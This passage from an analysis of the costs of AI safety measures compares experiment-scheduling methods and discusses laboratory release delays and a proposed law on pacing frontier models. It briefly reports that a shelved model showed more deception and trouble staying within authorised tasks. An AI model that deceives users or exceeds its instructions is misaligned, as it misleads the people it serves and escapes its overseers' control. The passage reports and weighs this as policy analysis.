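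On a smaller collection, every method found the same best model, but at different speeds. The agent that chose everything needed 10.7 experiments on average. Under the rule, the average was 14.7, about 37% more. With only three runs per method, this difference could be chance. The replay also included only experiments the company had already run, many of which its existing scheduling had selected. The tax on this one decision appears small, but the random method's good result suggests that the decision may not matter much for the final model's quality.

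### Delay at the laboratories

Leading AI laboratories have shown some willingness to accept delay for safety, but neither of the main recent examples involves giving decision authority to legible components. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

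The delay between the planned release and the next model was therefore at most two months. This delay is a time-to-deployment tax, and OpenAI also lost whatever it had spent preparing GPT-6.1 for release. But the company replaced one opaque model with another. Customers might have rejected an agent that deceived them or exceeded its instructions, so the decision could have been good business as well as a sacrifice for safety.

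Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation with a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Laboratories would also have to accept risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. If a laboratory produced a much stronger model every six months and couldn't do other useful work during the wait, the delay would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half.

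A laboratory gives up much less by proposing a delay than by delaying. Amodei is asking for a law that would also bind rivals, which fits the race models, where firms may accept restraint together that none would accept alone. A law could also help established laboratories if smaller competitors found it harder to comply. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

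Even if the laboratories accepted these delays, they might not agree to let only legible components make decisions. A laboratory that waits 90 days can still use the stronger model afterwards, but it would give up part of that model's performance for as long as it reserved decisions for legible components.
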